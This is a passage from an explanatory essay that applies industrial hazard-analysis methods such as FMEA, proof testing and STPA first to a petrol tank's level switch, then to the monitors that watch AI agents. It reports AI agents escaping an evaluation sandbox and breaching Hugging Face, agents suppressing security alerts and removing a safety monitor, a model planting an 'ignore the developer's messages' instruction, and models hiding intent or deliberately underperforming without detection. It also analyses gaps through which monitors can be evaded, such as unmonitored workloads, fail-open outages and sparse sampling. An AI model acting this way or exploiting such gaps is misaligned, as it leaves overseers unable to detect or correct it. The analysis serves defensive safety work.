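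The same analysis can show what a proof test adds. Stewart (2017), in *Are Your Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Tests Effective?*, describes a device with 100 dangerous failures per billion hours. The diagnostics detect 10 of these and the proof test detects 72 of the other 90, a proof-test coverage of 80%, leaving 18 undetected. In a second device, the diagnostics detect 90 and the same test detects only 2 of the remaining 10. Its proof-test coverage is 20%, but only 8 failures remain undetected. The second device is safer despite its lower coverage, so a record should give the rate of dangerous failures that neither the diagnostics nor the proof test detects.

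It should also name those failures where possible. In Stewart's example, technicians pump up the pressure on a sensor and watch the valve move. This test could miss a valve that doesn't seal, a response that is too slow, a faulty connection between the sensor and the process, and a weak power supply that disables the diagnostic alarms. Control Global advises buyers to ask the manufacturer which dangerous failures its recommended test does not fully cover.

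### The detection score and a common mistake

Many companies rank the rows of an FMEA by a risk priority number. ReliaSoft's *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* gives the formula as severity × occurrence × detection. Each of the three scores usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means people are unlikely to find the problem in time.

In the row for a monitor's own failure, the detection score should rate how likely someone is to notice that the monitor has failed. Analysts can easily score how well the monitor detects the hazard instead. Suppose a stuck level switch has a severity of 9 and an occurrence of 3. An analyst who knows that these switches sense liquid well gives a detection score of 2, for a total of 54. But if only a yearly test would reveal the stuck output, the score should be perhaps 9 and the total 243. The mistake is largest for the best sensors, which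 people are also least likely to doubt.

The mistake is easy to make because the same switch is a valid answer elsewhere in the worksheet. If the tank's level gauge sticks, the high-level switch can still respond to the rising petrol, but it can't if its own output is stuck.

Detection scores can mislead in another way, because they often describe tests that a company runs before it sells the product. ReliaSoft defines detection as finding the problem before it reaches the customer. Under the car industry's handbook, as corrected by the trade body AIAG (2020), a new, unproven test method can score 7 for detection if it is scheduled early enough to modify production tools before release. A manufacturer could earn a good score by testing a switch's design thoroughly, but a tank owner would still have no way of knowing that an installed switch had failed.

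Carmakers now have a supplementary FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), which covers faults that arise while the customer is driving. SAE International's *J1739* (2021) includes it. According to Quality Training Portal, FMEA-MSR replaces the occurrence score with a frequency score and the detection score with a monitoring score. Worksheets from Relyence, a software company, have separate columns for current diagnostic monitoring and system response.

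These columns are an improvement, but analysts could still enter a monitor as the means of detecting its own failure. A score also doesn't show how long detection takes. "Yearly wet test, up to 12 months" is more useful than a score of 9, because an analyst can put 12 months into the PFD formula and a manager can see what happens if the test is late.

### Ten fields for a monitor's entry

An adequate entry gives someone outside the original team enough information to decide whether the hazard analysis should still credit the monitor. Most of the fields below have a counterpart in a standard or in published guidance. Those marked "added" are recommendations based on the accidents and calculations described earlier.

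| Field | What to write | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and demand | The harmful event, and how often the monitor will have to act | Layer of protection analysis |
| Function credited | What the monitor and its response must do, and how quickly | FMEA and IEC 61508 |
| Silent failure modes | Each way the function can stop working unnoticed | FMEA and FMEDA |
| How and how soon revealed | The diagnostic or test for each failure, and the longest it could stay hidden | FMEA; maximum time added |
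| Last test and result | Date, method and finding | Bow-tie guidance asks for performance data; details added |
| Shared dependencies | Anything whose failure would also cause the demand or disable another control | Independence rules for IEC 61511 |
| Credit and evidence | The PFD and where its inputs came from | IEC 61508 |
| Action when down | What staff do from the moment they know the monitor is not working | FMEA's compensating provisions; US Department of Energy operating limits |
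| Owner | The person who has to keep the entry true | Bow-tie guidance |
| Events that void the credit | Changes after which nobody may rely on the PFD until someone reviews it | Added |

The last field covers the assumptions behind each PFD, which people can violate without touching the monitor. Motto's figures apply only if the plant has wired the switch so that its output turns off to signal an alarm. They also assume good maintenance and a useful life of 10 years. In *Failure Modes, Effects and Diagnostic Analysis*, Motto (2024) assumes that a related switch, the 2130, has an enhanced self-check enabled. If a technician turns that setting off, the switch still works, but its published failure rates no longer apply. These conditions are usually in a manufacturer's report that few people at the plant will read. The hazard record can restate them as a list of events that prompt a review.

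Plant experience can also invalidate the credit. Motto requires analysts to use the failure rate from a plant's own test records if it is higher than the predicted rate. Control Global recommends treating unusual dangerous failures as near misses and investigating their causes. If a gauge sticks 14 times in just over three months, as one did at Buncefield, analysts should also review the switch's entry, because each failure of the gauge could create a demand on the switch.

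### A tank's high-level switch in the record

A poor entry for a petrol tank might look like this:

| Hazard | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tank overflow | High-level switch fitted | Acceptable |

Someone at Buncefield could have truthfully written "high-level switch fitted" on any day in the 17 months before the fire.

An adequate entry for an imaginary Tank 4, which uses the relay version of the Rosemount switch, is longer:

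| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard and demand | Petrol overflows from Tank 4. The level reaches the switch about once in 20 years, after a gauge fault or an operator's mistake. |
| Function credited | When petrol reaches the fork, the switch, controller and inlet valve stop the flow within 60 seconds. |
| Silent failure modes | (a) The switch's output stays on or changes too slowly. (b) A technician leaves the bypass on after a test. (c) The controller does not pass on the trip. (d) The valve sticks open or leaks when closed. |
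| How and how soon revealed | (a) Diagnostics find 56% of dangerous failures within an hour. The yearly wet test finds 75% of the rest, and the others last until replacement. (b) The control room displays active bypasses, and each new shift checks them. (c) The yearly test. (d) The yearly test finds about 70% and does not check for leaks. The others last until the overhaul at 10 years. |
| Last test and result | 14 May 2026. Technicians raised the petrol to the fork. The output turned off in 6 seconds and the valve closed in 31. A second technician confirmed that the bypass was off. |
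| Shared dependencies | The switch shares no sensor or wiring with the level gauge. The gauge's automatic cut-off uses the same valve, so it gets no separate credit. |
| Credit and evidence | PFD 0.05, a risk reduction of 20, leaving one overflow in 400 years. The switch's rates come from its FMEDA and the other rates are generic. |
| Action when down | Stop filling Tank 4 until the function passes a full test. |
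| Owner | Instrument maintenance manager, by name |
| Events that void the credit | A missed test; a different model or output; a change of liquid or filling rate; a second demand within five years; a switch or valve more than 10 years old; plant records that show a higher failure rate. |

The switch accounts for only about 0.0015 of the PFD of 0.05. Most of the rest comes from the valve, assuming the failure rate that Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee use for illustration and Stewart's estimate that a test of full valve movement finds about 70% of failures. The entry "High-level switch fitted" therefore omits the valve, which is the part most likely to let the tank overflow.

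The yearly wet test gets its own entry, with its own failure modes. In Motto's full procedure, technicians inspect the switch, bypass the trip, check the mode setting, bring liquid up to the fork, take it away and remove the bypass. In a shorter version, they hold a magnet against a marked point on the switch, which forces the output off without liquid. For the relay version of the switch, the full test detects 75% of silent failures and the magnet test 69%.

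The difference looks small because these percentages cover only failures inside a correctly installed switch. If someone mounted the fork too high in the tank, the switch would pass the magnet test every year. A technician in a hurry might use the magnet and record a pass, so the entry for the test should require technicians to note the method they used. Control Global recommends that technicians sign off each step, with a second signature where necessary.

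### STPA and failures with no broken part

An FMEA table has no row for an accident in which every part works. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers such accidents by treating safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller's beliefs about the process make up its process model. If those beliefs are wrong, the controller can do the wrong thing even though nothing has broken.

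The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides STPA into four steps. First, analysts identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next, they draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Then they ask how each control action could be hazardous, for example if the controller doesn't take it, takes it at the wrong time or stops it too soon. Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each hazardous case.

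One unsafe control action for the tank is that the supervisor does not stop the flow when the petrol reaches the maximum level. The likely explanation is that the supervisor believes there is still room. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a template for tracing such a belief to its cause. In the template, the controller believes something false because the feedback was incorrect, and the feedback was incorrect because, for example, a sensor failed.

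A failed sensor would also appear in an FMEA, but the handbook's other causes might not. Feedback can arrive late, or arrive on time but be ignored or misread, as when a level display is hidden behind other windows. A controller that receives nothing may assume a default value, and for a monitor the natural default is "no alarm". The designers may also never have provided the feedback. Thomas, in *STPA intro*, describes a pilot who expected the autothrottle to "wake up" and add thrust automatically but lacked adequate feedback to tell whether it would. The pilot could therefore keep relying on protection that was not available.

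Even correct feedback can mislead. An aircraft's wheels can lock during braking while the aircraft is still moving. A wheel-speed sensor then correctly reports zero, and the braking computer could incorrectly determine that the aircraft has stopped and no longer needs to brake.

Analysts can apply the same method to the monitor's own condition. Suppose the unsafe action is a supervisor continuing to fill the tank while the high-level switch is disabled. The supervisor believes the switch works, so the analyst asks what feedback would correct that belief. At Buncefield, nothing in the control room would have shown that the check lever was down. An analyst could have found this gap without understanding what the lever did.

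### What each method misses

FMEA depends on the list of parts and the failures analysts imagine for each. It usually considers one failure at a time, so it can overlook an event that both requires a protection and disables it. Leveson and Thomas give an example from 2013. After an aircraft battery malfunctioned, an environmental control system should have opened valves to remove the smoke, but the same malfunction shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves had no power.

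The handbook reports that in every comparison carried out, STPA found all the scenarios that traditional methods found and many others, at much lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because Leveson and Thomas are leading proponents of STPA, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at STPA's own workshops at MIT. A more convincing argument for STPA is that a method that starts from broken parts will tend to miss accidents in which no part breaks. For similar reasons, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to study how people could lose control of AI systems.

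But STPA cannot supply a PFD. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and human behaviour are not random in the way probability calculations require. That may be a good reason not to invent a failure rate for a confused supervisor, but a plant still has to decide how often to test its switch. STPA also tends to stop at a coarser level of detail, so an analyst can list "sensor failure" as a cause without discovering that the relay version of the switch has four times as many silent failures as another version.

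Its results also depend on the control structure the analysts draw. If they leave out the contractor who tests the switch, they will probably miss the mistakes that contractor could make. The fourth step relies heavily on imagination, and some of the handbook's lists of causes end in "Etc." In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

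A plant can use both methods for the same entry. The FMEDA gives a rate for each failure mode, and these rates go into the PFD. Scenarios from STPA usually have no rate, so the analyst should list them among the silent failure modes without one and try to remove them from the design. For a switch with a check lever, that could mean adding a pin like the one TAV added after the Buncefield fire, or a signal that shows the lever's position in the control room. If neither is possible, the analyst should assume that the lever is down and give the switch no credit.

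## How monitors around AI systems fail silently

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It usually writes out its reasoning along the way, and a monitor can read this text, which researchers call the chain of thought, together with the agent's actions. The monitor has to detect many kinds of harmful behaviour in long records of text, whereas a high-level switch has to detect only petrol at a certain height. As with the switch, the monitor has to receive a signal, determine whether it indicates the hazard and send an alert, and someone has to respond in time.

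### OpenAI's monitoring pipeline

OpenAI published a description of its internal monitoring on 29 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* describes the monitoring system's four layers, which use little computing power on most activity and much more on the few cases that look suspicious.

The first layer consists of activation probes. A model produces internal numbers called activations as it runs, and a probe is a small classifier that checks them for patterns associated with bad behaviour. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear, in case they missed something.

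In the second layer, a reviewer model checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. Reinforcement learning of the most advanced models and OpenAI's own use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward.

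If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads more of the history and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's records with network logs and other outside evidence, then determines whether to alert a person. High-priority alerts typically reach security and training staff within 15 minutes of the initial alert.

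The monitoring is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working without waiting for the result of the review, although some critical alerts pause the work automatically. Most of the pipeline is therefore an alarm that depends on a human response, and only the automatic pause is an interlock.

When an AI system has four layers of monitoring, the later layers mostly examine what the earlier ones pass on, so they don't provide four layers of protection. If one layer wrongly clears a harmful event, the later layers may never examine it. If three layers in a row each pass on 90% of harmful events, only about 73% reach a person.

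The pipeline can lose its protection in six main ways:

| Failure | Step | What staff would probably see |
|---|---|---|
| The activity never reaches the monitor | Receiving | No flags from that activity |
| The monitor stops and the agents carry on | Receiving or deciding | Fewer flags |
| The agent's reasoning becomes less informative | Receiving | Fewer flags, as if the agent behaved better |
| The monitor judges a harmful event harmless | Deciding | A record that the event passed review |
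| The alert reaches nobody | Sending | Nothing, unless someone reads the log |
| The response comes too late | Responding | An alert, but after the harm |

### The evaluations that nobody monitored

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

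*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, at the time of the incident, OpenAI had monitors reading chains of thought in many of its advanced reinforcement learning runs and a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. They did not run on the evaluations in which the incident happened. The monitors had not broken, so a test the day before would have revealed the problem only if it also checked which activity they received. OpenAI later found that its monitors were very effective at flagging the agents' behaviour and that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, although it had improved the monitors with hindsight.

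Workload coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that its monitor receives. It differs from diagnostic coverage and proof-test coverage, which measure the share of failures found. High workload coverage can be misleading if harmful behaviour is concentrated in the activity the monitor does not receive.

Harmful behaviour was likely to be concentrated in the Hugging Face evaluations. OpenAI ran them without many of the safeguards that it gives its customers, so that the results would show what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise computer systems during this evaluation more than a hundredfold. If a company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, but harmful behaviour is 100 times as common in the other 5%, about 84% of the harmful behaviour goes unmonitored.

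According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the monitors were missing because the company's chain-of-thought monitoring had historically concentrated on internal coding rather than research. The need to measure the models' full abilities does not explain their absence, because an asynchronous monitor only reads what an agent has done and would not have lowered the scores.

Other people and monitors did detect problems. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation and found the messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

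Another alert on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. The responders took the service offline and withdrew the agents' credentials. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the messages or understand their significance, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to its own agents until 19 July, and it made the connection a day later.

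Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. As with the sticking gauge at Buncefield, staff knew of individual faults, but the people who could have recognised their importance never heard about them. This weakness is separate from the missing monitors, and either alone might have been enough to let the incident happen. If the chain-of-thought monitors had run on the evaluations in June, their alerts would still have gone to a company that had decided not to stop a run after a similar warning.

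OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. For models in the class of its successor, GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers all tool use.

A monitor can cover less traffic than its rules require. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, says that about 10% of the Codex traffic OpenAI intended to monitor may have escaped review between May and July. Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, and Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that this traffic included incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity evaluations. If 100 transcripts contain harmful behaviour, reviewers sampling at that rate have an 18% chance of seeing at least one of them. There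 would have to be about 350 such transcripts for the chance to reach 50%.

### A monitor that stops while the agents continue

A monitor fails open if the activity it monitors continues when the monitor is lost, and fails closed if the activity stops. Agents in an asynchronous pipeline don't wait for reviews, so if the reviewer model or the program that sends it transcripts crashes, the pipeline fails open unless its designers have added a way to detect missing reviews. The number of flags drops to zero, as it would on a day when every agent behaved well.

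*From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) divides the failures of AI systems into 11 layers, from hardware to agents' reasoning. It lists silent failure, undetected drift and alert fatigue as typical failures of the monitoring layer.

A company could make agents wait for the monitor, or stop them when reviews fail to arrive. Staff would then notice a monitor crash at once, because it would halt all work that uses the agents. But these interruptions would also give them a reason to bypass the monitor, much as nuisance warnings gave airline pilots a reason to pull a circuit breaker. A partial outage is harder to notice, because a pipeline that loses one transcript in 20 still produces reviews steadily.

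### Harmful events that pass review

Even a working monitor that receives every event will miss some harmful ones. Its recall, the share of harmful events shown to it that it flags, depends on the model that does the reviewing. In OpenAI's tests, as Diario TI describes them, reviewers built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because OpenAI had tuned the reviewer's instructions for Sol.

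Moving a monitor to a cheaper model could therefore reduce its recall without producing an error, especially if the company keeps the old instructions. A hazard record that lists the monitor only as "AI reviewer" omits the model and its instructions, just as "Rosemount 2120" omits which version of the level switch a plant has installed.

A reviewer that reads one step at a time can also miss harm that is spread across several steps. An agent might collect a password in one step, copy a file in another and send a message in a third, and each step could look like routine work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that existing evaluations had not captured, and paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added monitoring of trajectories, the complete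 sequences of steps that an agent takes.

People can make the same kind of mistake as a reviewer model. On 27 June, the responders received a true alert and identified much of its cause, but the on-call staff judged that the run could continue. A wrong judgement like this can be worse than no review, because it leaves a record that someone has already investigated.

### Reasoning that reveals less

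A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning depends on the agent writing down what it is about to do. OpenAI found that monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs worked far less well than monitoring its chain of thought. If the model's reasoning becomes less informative, the monitor therefore becomes less effective, even if nobody has changed it. The monitor has then failed dangerously although it still catches some cases, like a leak sensor that has lost half its sensitivity.

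Training can make a monitor fail silently. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising models for "bad thoughts" made them hide their intent without stopping most of their misbehaviour. Suppose a model sometimes cheats on a task and usually mentions it in its reasoning. If a grader lowers the reward whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model earns more when it cheats without mentioning it than when it cheats openly. Further training then makes unmentioned cheating more common, even if the model has no wish to deceive.

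OpenAI has a policy against grading a model's chain of thought (CoT) in training, but it did so by accident during reinforcement learning (RL). Its staff reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that the mistake affected some training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two smaller models. OpenAI had already released all of them when a new automated system found the error in records of past training runs. The company saw no clear reduction in how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

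Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, commented on a draft and then published its own assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI, and estimates that the company's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. Two findings support this. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on that test, but did not repeat that of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

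The remaining concern is a loss too small or too specific for these tests to detect. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories. Redwood imagines that the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and that the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. That would be about 15 trajectories in a million (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). So few cases would hardly change the average scores, but the training is so extensive that they might still teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. The monitorability test could miss this change, because the rest of the reasoning would be unaffected.

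Redwood considers it plausible but unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the mistake suppressed such statements. Even if it did, Redwood expects the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do something harmful, and OpenAI would mainly have lost early evidence about what the model was inclined to do. OpenAI ran experiments in which graders influenced the reasoning in various ways. Nearly all of them had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties but notes that others may change faster.

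Engineers would call the loss that Redwood imagines a test-independent failure, because the monitorability test does not measure what has changed.

Redwood also notes that Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the chains of thought of three models to graders in 8% of training episodes. It warns against focusing only on this error, because two other training practices might each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Companies sometimes train new models on text from earlier ones, which could pass on uninformative reasoning, and training on a model's final answers can also affect how it reasons.

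OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Because these results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade, they show what Astra can do rather than what it usually does.

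OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may behave better, but if the flags depend partly on the model's reasoning, the monitor may also be missing more. Suppose Sol does 100 harmful things and the monitor flags 80, whereas Astra gets 40 flags. If the monitor still catches 80% of harmful actions, Astra has done 50 harmful things. If it now catches only 40%, Astra has done 100, as many as Sol. The number of flags alone cannot show which explanation is right, though OpenAI's separate alignment evaluations favour the first.

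### Alerts that wait and responses that come too late

A correct alert helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it. According to Diario TI, false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for all its work. Only alerts from training its most advanced models can page a responder at any hour. Alerts from other monitored activity reach people during working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex traffic.

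This differs from OpenAI's August technical report, according to which the most severe alerts resulted in a page at any time of day. An analyst who copied that sentence into a hazard record without noting which activity it applied to could, by October, have been crediting a response that was not available.

Reviewing alerts only during working hours could have mattered in the Hugging Face incident, because the breach began on Saturday 11 July. Under the October arrangements, an alert about an evaluation that morning would probably have waited until Monday, the last day of the intrusion, unless the system had paused the evaluation automatically.

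People need time to understand an alert after it arrives. OpenAI expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also moving towards reviewing its most sensitive activity at least every 30 minutes. Even if every part of the pipeline meets its target, an agent that does something harmful just after one review could continue for 75 minutes: 30 until the next review, 15 while the alert reaches someone, and 30 while that person investigates.

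Responses can be faster. NDTV Profit reports that in September OpenAI's monitors took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and that a person started reviewing the case three minutes later.

Whether 75 minutes is too long depends on the hazard. At Hugging Face, more than a day passed between the agents' escape and the breach, so responders would have had time to intervene. But an agent can delete a database or publish private information in seconds. An asynchronous monitor cannot prevent that kind of harm the first time, though it can help people limit the consequences or prevent a repeat.

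The activity continues even if nobody responds to an alert, so the human step also fails open. OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

### Failures with no faulty component

Several of these failures involve no broken part, so some researchers have turned from listing failures to studying whole organisations. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They asked how people could become unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

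They set aside FMEA because it catalogues how individual components fail and is less suited to risks that arise from their interactions. They rejected fault trees and bow-tie diagrams for similar reasons. They also considered assigning probabilities to each step towards a loss of control, but no catastrophic case has ever occurred from which to estimate them.

Instead they used STPA and two other methods. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) identifies missing responsibilities and feedback in a description of how a system should work. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) identifies how ordinary variation in the work of people and machines could combine to cause harm even when every control works as designed.

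STPA identified the risk that a command to stop the agent comes only after the agent has done damage. The command may be late because the person in charge recognises the danger but has to wait for the organisation's decision procedure, or because the warning sits in a queue. FRAM identified a similar risk with code. A monitor that reviews finished sessions may produce its risk score after a human reviewer has approved the agent's code and the company has added it to its software.

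Using STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found that companies' published safety frameworks describe monitoring in some detail but do not say who has the authority to pause or restrict the AI. They also found someone with the authority to expand its use but no one with the authority to reduce it. A company might have such a person without disclosing it. Still, OpenAI's plans after the Hugging Face incident include clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that this question mattered in practice there.

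The FRAM analysis also identified what the researchers call correlated control drift. One part of the company sets the agent's permissions, the alert thresholds and the requirements for code review. Over months, exceptions to the permissions accumulate, staff remove alert rules that have never caught anything, and reviewers receive more code but no more time. Each change may look reasonable, although a removed rule may still be needed to catch a rare hazard. Because the changes respond to the same pressures and all weaken protection, the controls can lose their independence without any event that anyone would record as a failure.

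Replacing the agent's model can make a monitor less effective suddenly rather than gradually. Staff have adjusted the monitor to the old model's habits, and the new model may have different abilities and write its reasoning differently. The gap appears on the day of the replacement, although nobody has changed the monitor. GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability shows that a new model can change the signal in this way. The events that void an AI monitor's credit should therefore include replacing either the model that does the work or the one that reviews it.

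These findings are possibilities rather than observations. Carlucci and colleagues used only public documents, so they analysed how companies say the work is done and could not confirm that drift or late intervention occurs. They did not rank the hazards because they had no data on frequency. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios.

A company does not have to set FMEA aside when it maintains a hazard record. A crashed reviewer or a page that reaches nobody fits easily into an FMEA. The missing coverage in the Hugging Face incident would fit too, but only if the analysts had listed every kind of activity separately and asked what would happen if it were not connected to the monitor. FMEA is much less likely to reveal several controls drifting in the same direction, which is where the other methods add most.

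### Failures that the monitored system causes

FRAM assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent deliberately adapting to evade monitoring would violate this assumption. The usual PFD formulas assume that demands occur independently of failures, and such an agent would violate that assumption too.

A crashed reviewer, a forgotten workload and an alert sent to the wrong person are accidents in which the agent plays no part, and a company might reasonably estimate from its own records how often reviewers crash. But an agent that can change a company's software may also be able to change the monitor. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one agent had suppressed security alerts and another had removed a safety monitor.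 OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the research organisation METR and Redwood Research found flaws in July and August that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. They had not verified the fixes that OpenAI reported.

Suppose a monitor is down 1% of the time and an agent does ten harmful things a year. If the outages are unrelated to the agent's actions, the monitor misses one harmful action every ten years on average. If the agent disables the monitor before each harmful action, or acts only when it is off, the monitor misses all ten every year. The 99% availability figure would still be accurate, but it would be almost useless for judging how much protection the monitor gave.

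An AI agent can remove a monitor without intending to escape, for example because it has misunderstood an instruction. Clearer instructions might prevent another misunderstanding, but they probably wouldn't stop a persistent tendency to avoid oversight. OpenAI is testing whether its models have that tendency. In both cases, the monitored system's own actions remove the protection, and the time between past failures is a poor guide to when the next one will happen.

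Persistence can have a similar effect even if the agent never touches the monitor. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. If a monitor misses one possible route in 1,000, an agent that tries one route at random has a 0.1% chance of going unseen, but an agent that makes 1,000 independent tries has a 63% chance of going unseen at least once. A working monitor should flag many of the other attempts first, so the missed route matters most when those attempts look harmless or when nobody acts on the flags.

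## How silent failures of AI monitors can be revealed

OpenAI has sometimes taken days or weeks to discover what its models had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, covers six incidents the company disclosed. On 15 May 2026 an internal model looking for revenue figures used an access key it had found in public code, and OpenAI discovered this ten days later. On 18 July another model added unrelated instructions to its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found the instructions on 9 August.

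A company can find faults in its monitors sooner if it tests for them, as plants do with proof tests. Each check reveals some failures and misses others:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat with a fail-closed default | The monitor has crashed or lost its connection | Activity that nobody connected to it; wrong judgements |
| Comparing running workloads with monitored ones | Activity that never reaches the monitor | Wrong judgements; unanswered alerts |
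| Harmless seeded event, followed to a person's response | Lost alerts and slow responses | Faults in workloads where nobody plants an event |
| Labelled test set | Missed judgements on known kinds of harm | Missed judgements on unfamiliar kinds |
| Audit of unflagged activity | Missed judgements in real work | Very rare misses; harm that the auditor also overlooks |
| Retest after a change of model, prompt or threshold | Lost calibration | The effect of changes that nobody reported |

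### Heartbeats and fail-closed defaults

A heartbeat is a short message that a monitor sends at regular intervals while it is running. If the messages stop, a separate program raises an alarm. With a fail-closed default, the program also pauses the agents until the monitor is running again.

If a reviewer model crashes once a month and staff take three days to notice the lack of flags, the agents work without a monitor about 10% of the time. A heartbeat that exposes each crash within five minutes cuts this to about 0.01%. But if the reviewer catches only 80% of the harmful events it reads, the overall chance of missing one falls from 28% to 20%, and no heartbeat can lower it further. The heartbeat doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgements, so it can't reveal low recall, even in a reviewer that judges every transcript harmless.

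Some outages also do not stop the heartbeat. If agents produce 1,000 transcripts an hour and the reviewer can read only 900, then after a day 2,400 are waiting and a new one waits more than two and a half hours. The heartbeat would reveal the backlog if it included the age of the oldest unread transcript. If the software around the reviewer records "no flag" whenever the reviewer returns an error, the agents keep running and the fail-closed default never takes effect.

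*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends fail-closed behaviour when an AI system cannot tell whether an instruction comes from a legitimate source. It is an opinion piece without measurements, and it concerns doubtful instructions rather than crashed monitors, but the same reasoning applies to both. It also proposes automating low-risk actions while requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. A company could likewise fail closed only for high-risk actions, so that during a monitor outage an agent could still read files but not delete or send them. Staff would then have less reason to bypass the monitor than if every outage stopped all work.

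### Comparing what runs with what the monitor receives

The OpenAI evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach had no chain-of-thought monitor, so there was nothing to send a heartbeat. Virtualization Review's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach, Adds New Safeguards* (2026) explains that OpenAI had prioritized workloads that could combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The cybersecurity evaluations turned out to combine them too.

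A company can find such a gap by comparing a list of all running agents with a list of the agents whose activity reaches the monitor. The first list should come from a system that agents cannot run without, such as the one that allocates processors or issues login credentials. If it comes from a register where teams sign up for monitoring, the agents of a team that forgot to sign up will be missing from both lists, and the comparison will not reveal the gap.

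The comparison also has to count individual actions within each workload. About 10% of Codex traffic may have escaped review while Codex was on OpenAI's list of monitored activity. This count could have exposed the shortfall. If agents made 40,000 tool calls yesterday and the monitor received 36,000, someone has to find out what happened to the other 4,000.

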